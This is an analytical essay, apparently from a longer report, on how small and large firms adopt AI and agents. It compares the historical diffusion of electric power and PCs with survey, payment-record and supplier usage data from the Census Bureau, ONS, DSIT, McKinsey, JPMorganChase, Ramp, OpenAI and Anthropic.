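### Renting the technology or buying it

Small manufacturers got electric power partly because they could rent it. Many could not afford a power plant, and some had already been renting power from a turning shaft along with floor space in a large building. By 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for anyone who needed only a little power, because small steam engines wasted so much fuel. Growing electric utilities then reached these customers with offers like one Devine describes from 1905, when the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and provide the engineering and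 installation for free.

In 1909, factories' own generators powered 64% of motor capacity in manufacturing. By 1919, utilities powered 57%. Utilities found it harder to win over firms that had already paid for their own generators, since few owners wanted to scrap working equipment. Small firms with no generators had an unusual advantage because they had nothing to scrap.

Cloud computing lets a firm rent storage and software by the month instead of buying a server, housing it and paying someone to maintain it, much as utilities let firms buy electricity instead of running their own generators. In Eurostat's 2023 survey, about 42% of small enterprises in the EU paid for cloud services, compared with 78% of large ones. The gap remained wide even though renting removes most of the fixed cost. Many of these firms also bought only simple services, most commonly email, so paying for the cloud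 does not mean a firm has reorganised its work.

Industrial robots have spread to few firms because they are hard to rent and most firms have little use for them. The US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, which Acemoglu and colleagues analysed in *Automation and the Workforce*, found that about 2% of American firms used robots by 2018, while about a third used cloud services. A robot needs floor space, safety barriers, programming and a steady flow of similar parts, which a restaurant or a law firm does not have. Most American firms are outside manufacturing, so the share that could use robots was always small.

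The firms that used robots were large and employed roughly 16% of workers, so weighting by employment would make robots look about eight times as common as counting firms would.

Agents resemble cloud computing in price and delivery, and almost every firm has some office work for them. But firms may need help applying agents, as they did with electric motors. Detroit Edison lent engineers as well as motors, because a motor raised output only if someone applied it properly. A $20 agent subscription does not usually include someone to visit a small firm and work out which jobs to hand over.

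### Shorter lags and deeper differences between countries

Technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

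Over two centuries, the lags before new technologies reached poor countries converged towards those in rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they were used widened. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) showed this in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* by separating two features of each country's adoption curve. A late arrival shifts the whole curve to the right, while less intensive use lowers it, even many years after arrival. A poor country might get its first mobile phones soon after a rich one and still have far fewer per head decades later.

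Early use of AI fits this pattern. Anthropic offered its chatbot Claude in many countries within a short time. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) puts Singapore's use at 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict, and India's at 0.27 times. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. The figures cover one company's product, and people in some countries may prefer a rival, but differences in launch dates are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

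Comin's results concern countries, so they do not directly show how large and small firms differ. However, the software figures for Europe suggest a similar pattern among firms, because small firms can buy the same programs as large ones but use them much less. For agents, the date when a small firm first gets access may soon be of little use to forecasters, and the number of tasks it then gives the agent will matter more.

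### Personal computers, the internet and generative AI at work

Generative AI, which produces text and images, has reached individual workers at least as fast as earlier office technologies did. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and compared their answers with older government surveys. They measured time from each technology's first mass-market launch, using the release of the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

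| Technology | Years since launch | Used anywhere | Used at work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal computer | 3 | 20% of adults | 25% of workers |
| Internet | 2 | 20% of adults | – |
| Generative AI | 2 | 39% of adults | 28% of workers |

Generative AI's lead is large for use anywhere but small for use at work. The early internet surveys did not measure use at work in the same way, but a federal survey found that about 42% of employed Americans aged 25 and over used the internet at work in September 2001, six years after its launch. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which the share of American employees who used AI at work rose from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025.

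Hobbyists and some offices had small computers before 1981, so measuring from 1977 instead would make PC adoption look slower. The difference in cost matters more than the choice of launch date. An employer had to spend thousands of dollars on a PC, whereas a worker could use ChatGPT for free on an existing computer. AI has therefore spread quickly partly because firms had already spent forty years buying computers and internet connections.

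All these series count workers rather than firms. Suppose a hundred firms have ten workers each, and 28% of all the workers use generative AI. Those 280 users could all work at 28 of the firms, or every firm could have two or three. Owners might not know about this use, because workers can use personal accounts, so a survey of firms could show much lower use than a survey of their staff.

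## Surveys of firms

Around the end of 2025, the US Census Bureau estimated that 18% of American firms used AI, while a survey of American executives put the figure at 78%. Allen attributes the gap to which firms took part, who answered for them, and how the researchers worded the question and weighted the replies. In a firm of five people, the answer can depend on whether one person's chatbot account counts as use.

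Most surveys cover AI of any kind. Few cover agents specifically, and the results of two that do differ by a factor of about twenty.

### How the Census Bureau counts

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* describes the main American source. Each year the bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses with employees and divides them into six groups. Every two weeks it invites one group of about 200,000 to fill in an online questionnaire, so each business gets an invitation every 12 weeks. The survey excludes farms, religious organisations and public bodies, among others.

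The survey is voluntary, and only about one business in ten responds. To correct for this, the bureau gives more weight to the kinds of firm that reply less often, grouping firms by state, industry and three size classes. This would correct for restaurants replying less often than accountants, but not for restaurants that use AI replying more often than similar ones that don't. If AI users were a quarter more likely to reply than comparable non-users, a measured rate of 25% would mean a true rate of 21%. AI users could also be less likely to reply, which would make the measured rate too low. In late 2025, another 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI.

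### Two changes of wording

Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". If the kitchen firm's owner used a chatbot only to write payment reminders, she could reasonably have answered no. The bureau then widened the question to cover "any of its business functions", so she would now answer yes.

Under the old wording, measured use rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The new wording raised it to about 18% almost at once. Allen's figures imply a rise from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from 23% to 33% in professional services. Manufacturers had presumably been using AI in their offices without counting it as production. A federal government shutdown also halted the survey for six weeks just before the wording changed, and the two series do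 not overlap.

The second change followed a presidential order. Since 19 October 2026 the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It also replaced examples that were mostly technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with ones that are mostly jobs, such as marketing, coding and customer service. An owner who uses a chatbot might hesitate to call it super intelligence, but the mention of marketing might remind her that she uses it for advertisements.

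The rewording has made little visible difference so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running record of the Census results, shows use at 24.6% of firms in the last survey with the old name. The first two surveys with the new name gave 24.2% and 25.0%, and the second of these covered the two weeks to 1 November. With about 20,000 replies, chance can move each result by half a percentage point or more. The new name and the new examples could also have opposite effects that cancel out.

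### Small firms in the Census figures

Willison averaged six consecutive surveys for each size of firm. The averages below run to 4 October 2026, before the change of name.

| Employees | Used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---:|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Below 50 employees, size makes almost no difference, and the smallest firms are slightly ahead of those with five to nine workers. One likely reason is that young firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI, as research cited by Allen shows.

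AI use among small firms seemed to stall earlier in the year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in use between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees. Fewer than 20% of firms with one to four workers used AI in that period, but that share had reached 23.3% by early October.

The figure for large firms probably understates how many have workers who use AI. About 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, so a firm with 250 workers almost certainly has at least one user, yet only about 41% of such firms answered yes. The person answering for a large company either doesn't know about colleagues' use or counts only the AI that the company has organised. The owner of a three-person firm is more likely to know about everyone's use, so the true gap between small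 and large firms in whether anyone uses AI is probably wider than the table shows.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the bureau added extra questions about AI. The earlier finding that 57% of users confined AI to three or fewer functions comes from those questions. The answers also showed that the headline figure misses some firms where workers use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% reported using it in a business function.

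Most firms that used AI had also reorganised very little. According to Tabarrok's summary, 64% changed nothing about the business to use it, 15% trained existing staff, 15% built new workflows and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. They resemble workplaces in 2000 that had email but had not changed how they operated.

Firms have predicted their short-term use of AI fairly accurately, at least in aggregate. In the same supplement, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and 21.7% were using it in the survey ending on 28 June 2026.

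### Britain and the European Union

The ONS, Britain's Office for National Statistics, gives firms a list of technologies and counts a firm as an AI user if it ticks at least one. Among firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. The share was 28% among firms with up to nine employees and 49% among those with 250 or more. Use varied more by industry than by size: 58% of information and communication firms used AI, compared with 13% in construction, the industry category closest to the kitchen firm's business.

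Listing technologies in a survey may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, and the British list includes robotics and image processing. Only 18% of firms with ten or more employees used large language models. The average number of listed technologies per user has risen only slightly, from 1.4 in 2023 to 1.6.

In June 2026 the ONS also began asking how extensively firms use AI. Only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees answered "extensively", which is 3.5% of all firms of that size. Among AI-using firms, 17% of those with up to nine employees reported extensive use, against 9% of those with 250 or more. Multiplying by the share of firms that use AI at all gives 4.8% of all firms in the smallest group and 4.4% in the largest, so large firms are more likely to use AI but not to use it extensively. However, larger firms were often unsure how to answer, and in a firm of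 four, two keen users can be enough for its use to count as extensive.

EU countries run a common yearly survey of firms with ten or more employees. Eurostat reported that 20% of these firms across the EU used AI in 2025, and the national results for 2026 point to a large increase.

- In Germany, use rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).
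- In Finland it rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).
- In Latvia it rose from 12.2% to 18.5%, according to the statistics office there, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, in *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

In Latvia, 15.3% of small firms and 62.9% of large ones used AI, a much wider gap than in Britain or America. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms were less likely than large ones to use AI in every European country it studied between 2021 and 2025. But a small Finnish firm may be more likely to use AI than a medium-sized Latvian one, since only 28.8% of Latvia's medium-sized firms used it.

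### Why executives report so much more

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, conducted with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 78% of firms in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, or 69% overall. In the American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them, which keeps out the impostors who can be common in paid online surveys.

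Allen thinks the mix of firms is probably the biggest reason for the gap with the Census. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only 38% of the executive sample. He also treats the 78% as employment-weighted, while Yotzov and colleagues describe it as a share of firms.

Weighting can explain only part of the difference, however. When the Census figures are also weighted by employment, they rise from 18% to 32%, which narrows the gap from 60 points to 46.

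The British figures suggest that question wording doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The executives chose from almost the same list of technologies as the ONS uses, and 71% of their firms used at least one. The ONS found half that share among firms with ten or more employees, even though it asked several months later, when use should have been higher.

The remaining factor is who answers the surveys. Executives may know of projects that office managers have never heard of. Executives may also feel pressure to look up to date, a bias that Allen thinks could raise the figures. Those who agree to answer a central bank's questions every month may run better-informed firms than those who decline. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

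Much of the AI use that executives report is light. Executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. Similarly, a European Central Bank survey found that about 70% of firms used AI but only about 7% made significant use of it. The surveys' results therefore differ far less on serious use than on any use, with the ONS putting serious use at 3.5% of firms and the central bank at 7%. The figures for serious use are the better starting point for forecasting delegation to agents.

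Polls by software vendors can exaggerate AI use even more. Suppose an accounting software company surveys 1,000 customers, 250 of whom use AI. If 12% of the users reply but only 4% of the others do, the company gets 30 replies from each group and reports that half of small firms use AI. The true share is 25% among its customers and probably lower among firms that keep their books on paper, which the survey did not include.

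Headlines can also leave out part of what a figure covers. The summary of EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives 42% as the share using "AI and AM", not AI alone. The figure also includes mid-cap companies, which are larger than small and medium-sized ones.

### Agents: 1% or 22%

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned one of the few surveys that asked ordinary firms about agents. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025 and asked for the person responsible for technology. The resulting report, *AI Adoption Research*, found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those users had "agentic AI", including pilots. Multiplying the two gives about 1% of all firms.

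Only 59 firms in the sample reported using agents, and some of them probably did not have agents in the current sense. Of the 59, 13% said they had used agents for more than two years, which would mean they started in early 2023 or before, when almost no such products were on sale. They may have been thinking of older automation. In follow-up interviews with 100 businesses, very few people could define agentic AI, so it is just as possible that some firms had an agent built into their software without knowing it.

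The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about the organisations they work for (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents at large organisations, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

But McKinsey's "smaller" organisations are those with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. A firm of 49 people that takes in $200,000 per worker has revenue of $9.8 million, about 1% of that limit. A manufacturer with 3,000 employees could also fall below the limit, and it would have a technology department to set up the agents.

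The figures also count people who chose to answer, rather than a representative set of firms. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that McKinsey weights its results by each country's share of world output. That corrects the balance between countries, but it does not bring in the missing hairdressers and kitchen fitters. Most of the distance between the two surveys is already there before anyone mentions agents:

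| | DSIT, early 2025 | McKinsey, smaller organisations, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use AI | 16% | about 89% |
| Use or scale agents, as a share of AI users | 7% | about 25% |
| Use or scale agents, as a share of all | about 1% | 22% |

The 89% is for McKinsey's whole sample, so the figure for smaller organisations may be a little lower. On these numbers, AI use is about five and a half times as high in McKinsey's sample, and agent use among AI users is about three and a half times as high. Multiplied together, these differences give the gap between the surveys. The year between the surveys explains some of both, since agents improved a great deal and became easier to buy. The gap would have been wider if both surveys had used the same standard, because DSIT counted pilots and McKinsey's 22% does not.

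Together, the two figures allow a rough estimate for small firms in late 2026, although neither describes them directly. About 23% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees now use AI. If between 7% and 25% of those use agents, then between 1.6% and 6% of all small firms do. The upper end assumes that small firms using AI are as likely to use agents as the much larger companies in McKinsey's sample, which seems unlikely. The true share could be higher than estimated if owners don't recognise agents built into their software.

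Delegating work to AI must be rarer than using it. In the DSIT survey, 67% of AI users reported significant human input or checking of AI output, and only 2% reported none. Reporting none is too strict a test of delegation, since an owner can delegate ordinary cases and still review the results. The answers also cover AI of every kind and predate most current agents. The ONS is exploring ways to measure "agentic workflows". A question about which tasks run without approval at each step would fill the largest gap in these surveys.

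The share of companies under $1 billion in revenue that were scaling agents stayed at 22%, even though agents got much better during the year and many of these companies could afford specialists. Among large organisations, the share rose 13 points in the same year. Changes in who answered the survey could explain some of this, but they would have to be large to hide rapid growth among the smaller companies.

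### The reasons firms give for holding back

About half the firms in the DSIT survey did not see AI as relevant to them. The most common barriers were the lack of an identified need and a shortage of skills. In construction, 88% of firms neither used AI nor planned to.

The concerns rank differently by severity. Among firms that cited ethical concerns, 80% called them significant, compared with 76% for high costs and 72% for unclear regulation. Clearer government rules might help firms with these concerns without affecting the larger group that sees no use for AI.

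The barriers firms report differ less by size than one might expect. In the ONS figures for June 2026, cost held back between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on size. Lack of expertise was most common among firms with 100 to 249 employees, at about 18%, rather than among the smallest firms. Of all firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers.

Those answers do not mean that small firms find AI easy. The ONS chart leaves out firms that said they had not tried to use AI, and those firms have had no chance to discover that they lack expertise. A company of 150 people is more likely to have started a project and found that nobody could finish it. Of the firms that lacked expertise, 62% were training their staff, compared with 26% of those with no barriers, which suggests that many had run into the problem while adopting AI.

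Under the threshold models described earlier, firms would answer "not relevant" because they have soundly judged that AI doesn't pay, while under the contact models they would do so because they lack information. The surveys support both explanations. A haulier told DSIT's interviewers that someone still has to collect the goods, which is true whatever AI can do. But a person who cannot define an agent is poorly placed to judge whether one would save the firm money. For agents, lack of information probably matters more now than it will once owners have seen one working in a similar business.

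Small firms that adopt AI tend to do so informally. In the DSIT interviews, micro and small businesses described adopting it by trial and error, while medium-sized and large ones more often required a calculation of the return. One micro business called its decisions "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". About 71% of adopters had considered AI for about a year before using it, much less time than the Iowa farmers took to adopt hybrid corn. However, that figure is biased towards quick decisions because it leaves out firms that are still deciding.

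Running costs also limit heavier users. About a fifth of respondents to the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said that operating costs, including charges for the text that models process, had limited their organisation's use. A small firm on a fixed monthly subscription avoids these charges until it reaches the plan's limits.

### Reported effects on jobs and productivity

Very few firms say AI has changed how many workers they employ. In the Census supplement, 2.3% reported that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% that it had reduced it and 95.7% that it had made no difference, according to Tabarrok. The answers were similar across firm sizes. *Empowering Small Business* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, says AI use is leading to job growth at small businesses. The Census figures give little support for that,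 since almost as many firms reported a decrease as an increase.

AI replaces employees' work at only about a tenth of the firms that use it, or roughly 2% of all firms. Among the firms where it does, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

In Britain, the ONS found that just under 7% of medium-sized firms using AI had cut staff because of it, and the share was slightly lower among small firms. Such surveys can miss jobs that were never created, since a five-person firm that decides not to hire a bookkeeper may well report no change. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

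The two surveys' productivity figures differ because they measure different things. In the DSIT survey, 56% of firms using AI reported that their employees had become more productive. The British executives were answering about sales per employee, and 89% of them, including those at firms without AI, reported no effect over three years. If 71% of British firms use AI and 11% report any effect, at most about 15% of users have seen an effect. That is close to the 12% of users in the DSIT survey whose revenue had risen. Many owners seem to believe that AI saves their staff time but have not yet turned that time into sales.

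Yotzov and colleagues estimate an average productivity gain from AI of 0.29% over the past three years. The figure is approximate because they calculated it from five broad answer options, counting any effect above 5% as 7.5% and any smaller one as 2.5%. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. American employees, answering the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

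Executives' longer forecasts deserve less trust than the six-month plans in the Census. In the same survey, 75% expected their firms to use AI within three years, up from 69%. That forecast looks low, because use in the British panel had risen by ten points in less than a year. Executives have also overestimated job cuts. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about half that share reported a reduction after the year ended.

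## Payment and usage records

Banks, card companies and AI suppliers record what firms do, so their data avoid the faulty memories and vague questions that affect surveys. But bank and card records show only that a firm paid for AI, not how the firm used it. A supplier's records show the work in detail but leave out firms that use a rival's product or no AI at all.

### Small businesses that have paid for AI

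The largest study of payments is *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses*, from the research institute of the bank JPMorganChase. Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua (2026) searched the accounts of 4.6 million small American businesses for payments to more than 500 AI tools. They counted a business as an adopter if it had ever paid for an AI service. By that measure, adoption rose from 1.7% in 2019 to 4.5% in 2022, 11.6% in 2024 and 17.7% by December 2025.

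If we assume a ceiling of 100%, the rise in the last year implies a logistic slope of about 0.5 per year. At that slope, adoption takes nine years to go from 10% to 90%. A lower ceiling would imply a steeper slope.

Because the measure is cumulative, a business that paid $20 for only one month, in 2023, still counts as an adopter in 2025. For a fixed group of firms, the count cannot fall, even if most of them have stopped using AI. Wheat and colleagues therefore also looked at how regularly firms paid. Of the firms that paid for AI at some point in 2025, about 36% were sporadic users, meaning they paid in fewer than half the months and were not among the biggest spenders. That share was about 45% in 2022 and 2023, so paying firms have become more regular customers.

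The records don't cover free tools or AI features inside other software. If agents reach small firms mainly through their accounting software, the records will miss most of the change.

The 17.7% is almost the same as the Census Bureau's 18% for the same period, but largely by coincidence. The Census figure covers only firms with employees, measures use in the past two weeks and includes free tools. Among the bank's customers with employees, 26.1% had paid for AI at some point, compared with 15.3% of those without. The study identifies firms with employees only approximately, since it counts any firm with more than $500,000 in yearly expenses as having them. Even so, the gap between 26% and 18% suggests that many firms have paid for AI without using it regularly.

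Having employees mattered more for AI adoption than revenue. Among businesses that took in less than $250,000 a year, 27.6% of those with employees had adopted AI, compared with 14.3% of those without. Among employers, the adoption rate was about two percentage points lower for those with higher revenue. Wheat and colleagues suggest that owners who work alone have no time to set up new tools. Another possible explanation is that some low-revenue employers are investor-funded startups, which tend to be keen on AI.

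Adoption varied even more by industry. It was 39.3% in the information industry, 8.9% in construction and 5.4% in transport and warehousing. JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the highest rates among millennial owners and slower adoption among older ones. Adoption could rise as older owners retire, even if none of them adopt AI.

### Why new firms look so fast

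In the study, firms founded in 2025 took six months to reach 10% adoption, while those founded in 2019 took 77 months. The last column below adds each group's months to January of its founding year.

| Founded | Months to reach 10% | Approximate date |
|---|---:|---|
| 2019 | 77 | June 2025 |
| 2020 | 62 | March 2025 |
| 2021 | 51 | April 2025 |
| 2022 | 37 | February 2025 |
| 2023 | 23 | December 2024 |
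| 2024 | 15 | April 2025 |
| 2025 | 6 | July 2025 |

All seven groups reached 10% within about seven months of one another. Counting from the middle of the founding year would move every date six months later without changing the gaps between them. Most of the difference in speed therefore comes from when the firms were founded relative to ChatGPT's release. A firm founded in January 2019, for example, spent nearly four years in business before anyone could use ChatGPT.

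New firms have some advantage in adopting AI. Of those founded in 2025, 6.5% were already paying for AI when they started operating, and within six months the group reached a level of adoption that older groups had taken years to reach. A new firm has no existing routines to replace, like the small manufacturers that had no generators to scrap when electric utilities arrived.

For forecasting, when firms adopted a product matters more than how old they were. Cheaper and better products reached firms of every age at about the same time, so agents that improved in a similar way would not need a new generation of firms in order to spread.

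### What a $20 payment can show

The median small business that paid for AI spent about $80 a month on it in 2022 and about $30 in 2025. The median fell because so many new customers arrived on cheap plans, even though established customers did not cut back. Firms that first paid in 2019 raised their spending from about $50 a month to $90, and those that started in 2024 went from $20 a month to $29 a month after a year. In 2025, 72% of paying firms bought only one AI service.

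At that price, most of these firms have probably bought a chatbot subscription for one person. But such a subscription can also include agents, as OpenAI's $20 plan does by covering ChatGPT, Codex and now Dots, so researchers cannot tell from bank records when a small firm moves from a chatbot to an agent.

### Card spending

Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes a monthly index of the share of its American customers that pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a share of 56.8% for October 2026. As Benaich explains, a business counts only if it made a payment during the month, so the index can fall when customers cancel.

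Ramp's figures from around September show that 50.0% of small businesses paid for AI, compared with 62.5% of medium-sized and 65.7% of large ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) finds that adoption in Ramp's data has grown more slowly among small businesses than among larger ones, and that industry matters much more than size.

Ramp's figures overstate adoption among ordinary small firms. In March 2026, 50.4% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, whereas 26.1% of the bank's small employers had ever done so by December 2025. Ramp attracts an unusual set of companies, many of them startups. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) puts adoption among the company's venture-backed customers at 80%. Ramp's index is a better guide to whether adoption is speeding up or slowing down than to how many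 small firms have adopted AI.

AI spending is uneven across firms. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI. Firms in the top 10% spent $801 and those in the top 1% spent $10,200, and the top 1% supplied 80% of the revenue that went to OpenAI and Anthropic. If that 1% cut its spending by a tenth, the other firms would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. Total spending therefore shows very little about the typical small firm.

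Spending also does not track use when prices fall. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer. A firm whose spending stayed the same could have bought 69% more tokens by late summer than in March.

Most of the money still goes on programming. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because companies were putting AI models into customer-service chatbots. A kitchen firm has no engineers, so it has had little part in the boom so far, but it could use AI to answer customers' questions.

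Sellers' records show rapid growth too, with some signs of slowing. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracked payments through the payment company Stripe to nearly 20,000 AI businesses. Their combined revenue rose 103% in the year to 8 November 2026, but over the last 13 weeks it grew at an annual rate of about 80%. The typical AI business grew by 41%, so larger sellers grew faster. These figures don't show whether the growth came from new customers or from existing ones spending more.

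### One agent, three rates of use

The clearest records of agent use come from OpenAI's Codex. Johnston and colleagues compared people with personal accounts, people on organisations' accounts and OpenAI's own staff in June 2026. The table's first two rows cover everyone active on ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, while the last two cover only Codex users over one week.

| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
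|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Share of output tokens from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Ran two or more agents at once | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Used a skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

All three groups had much the same product, so the gaps between them point to barriers outside the model.

OpenAI employs many programmers, who have the most use for Codex, but comparing people in the same job removes much of this difference between OpenAI and other organisations. Among legal staff elsewhere, the average user produced only 1.9% of their output tokens with Codex. At OpenAI, the average was above 90% in almost every department.

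In January 2026, OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters barely used Codex, although the company's engineers already used it for more than half of their AI output. In the departments that adopted it later, Codex's share of AI output reached about 20% in early April and then rose to roughly 75% within a month, during a company-wide campaign of training sessions and regular feedback. Codex also improved during those months, so training can't explain the whole increase. But lawyers elsewhere could use the same improved product, and most still weren't using it in June.

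This is good evidence that barriers outside the model matter, though it does not show which one matters most. OpenAI's staff had training, no usage limits, colleagues who had built the tool and an employer that wanted them to use it. A small firm can buy a subscription, but its staff won't have the tool's builders as colleagues. OpenAI's rate of use therefore shows what can happen when most barriers are gone, and is a poor forecast for a ten-person firm.

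The token shares also exaggerate how much work agents do. On personal accounts, the average Codex user generated roughly 20 times as much text with Codex as the average person did with ChatGPT. Some of the additional text reflects more work, but an agent also generates text at every step of a task, including steps that don't contribute to the result.

A "skill" in Codex is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with software attached, for a recurring task. Skill use is the closest measure in these records of the recurring work in this forecast. The share of Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Multiplying the two figures for organisations, 17.3% and 30.4%, suggests that about 5% of the people on their accounts used an agent with a skill. The share using agents for recurring work is probably lower, because some skills come preinstalled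 for one-off jobs such as making an image. The 5% also counts people rather than firms, and some of those people may check everything the agent does.

All the paper's authors worked for OpenAI or were paid by it, and the records are private. The paper also compares Codex users only with other users of OpenAI's products. This leaves out a hairdresser who uses no AI, which makes agents look more common than they are among workers in general. A programmer who chats with ChatGPT but uses Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, is counted as having no agent, which makes agents look less common than they are.

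### Growth among existing customers

Records from ChatGPT Enterprise show that use grew sevenfold in the nine months to March 2026, and existing customers accounted for about half of that growth.

Use accelerated among all customers at the same time in early 2026, whether they had joined recently or two years earlier. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the cause was something affecting customers in general, rather than the gradual learning that follows adoption. This resembles the bank's finding that firms of every age reached 10% at the same time. Both the breadth and depth of use can apparently jump when the products improve.

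The evidence on firm size comes from American public companies and does not extend to small firms. The median adopter had 2,934 workers and the median non-adopter had 424. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. Among adopters, however, larger companies used the product less per employee. According to the paper, the link between size and adoption could be steeper or flatter among small private firms. The non-adopters also include any company that uses only a rival's product.

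Companies that had earlier spent more per employee on selling and administration were also more likely to adopt, which could mean that good organisation helps. But excluding technology and research-heavy industries halved the estimated effect, which was then no longer statistically significant.

The gap between heavy users and the rest is widening. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of organisations by AI use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical organisations.

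Even very large companies have mostly not rebuilt their operations around AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the annual reports that large American companies must file with regulators. In 2025, 11% of the companies had AI deeply integrated into their business and another 10% used it in production. Legal penalties for misleading statements in these reports discourage exaggeration. But companies may also leave out an agent that saves the accounts department a few hours, so the scores are better at detecting major changes than routine delegation.

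### Looking for delegation

In Anthropic's usage records, automation means that people hand a task to the model instead of working through it together. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of business use of Claude through its API as automation, compared with about half of use in the chatbot. An API lets a firm's own software send requests to the model, and most customers buy it for automation. In the chatbot, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in the roughly eight months to August 2025.

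These figures show how people give instructions, but those people may still check every result. Greater use also does not necessarily mean more delegation. People in the countries that used Claude most were less likely to hand over whole tasks than people elsewhere, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of task.

Counting delegated tasks has become harder since then. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) explains that Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller requests, which the company's system labels as separate tasks, so one job can look like dozens. Use of agents for office work is also growing. Collab365 Spaces' *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the use of Cowork, another Anthropic agent, is for something other than software development.

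Other suppliers' records contain more information about tasks than about firms. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's Copilot that compares its uses across occupations and industries. Johnston and colleagues cite two studies of agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. In one of them, the more autonomous product did much more of the work than ordinary AI search and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. This is a reason to expect use to deepen after adoption, but it does not show how many firms have adopted agents.

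Agents that worked around the clock would spread a firm's token use evenly over the week, with 14.3% on each day. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of token use among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The later figure is about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions, and Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also found that work-related requests to Claude drop at weekends.

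Agents may have done more on Sundays even though Sunday's share of use fell. If total use doubled over the period, Sunday use rose by 29% and weekday use rose faster. A few companies buy most of the tokens, so the figures mainly describe those companies.

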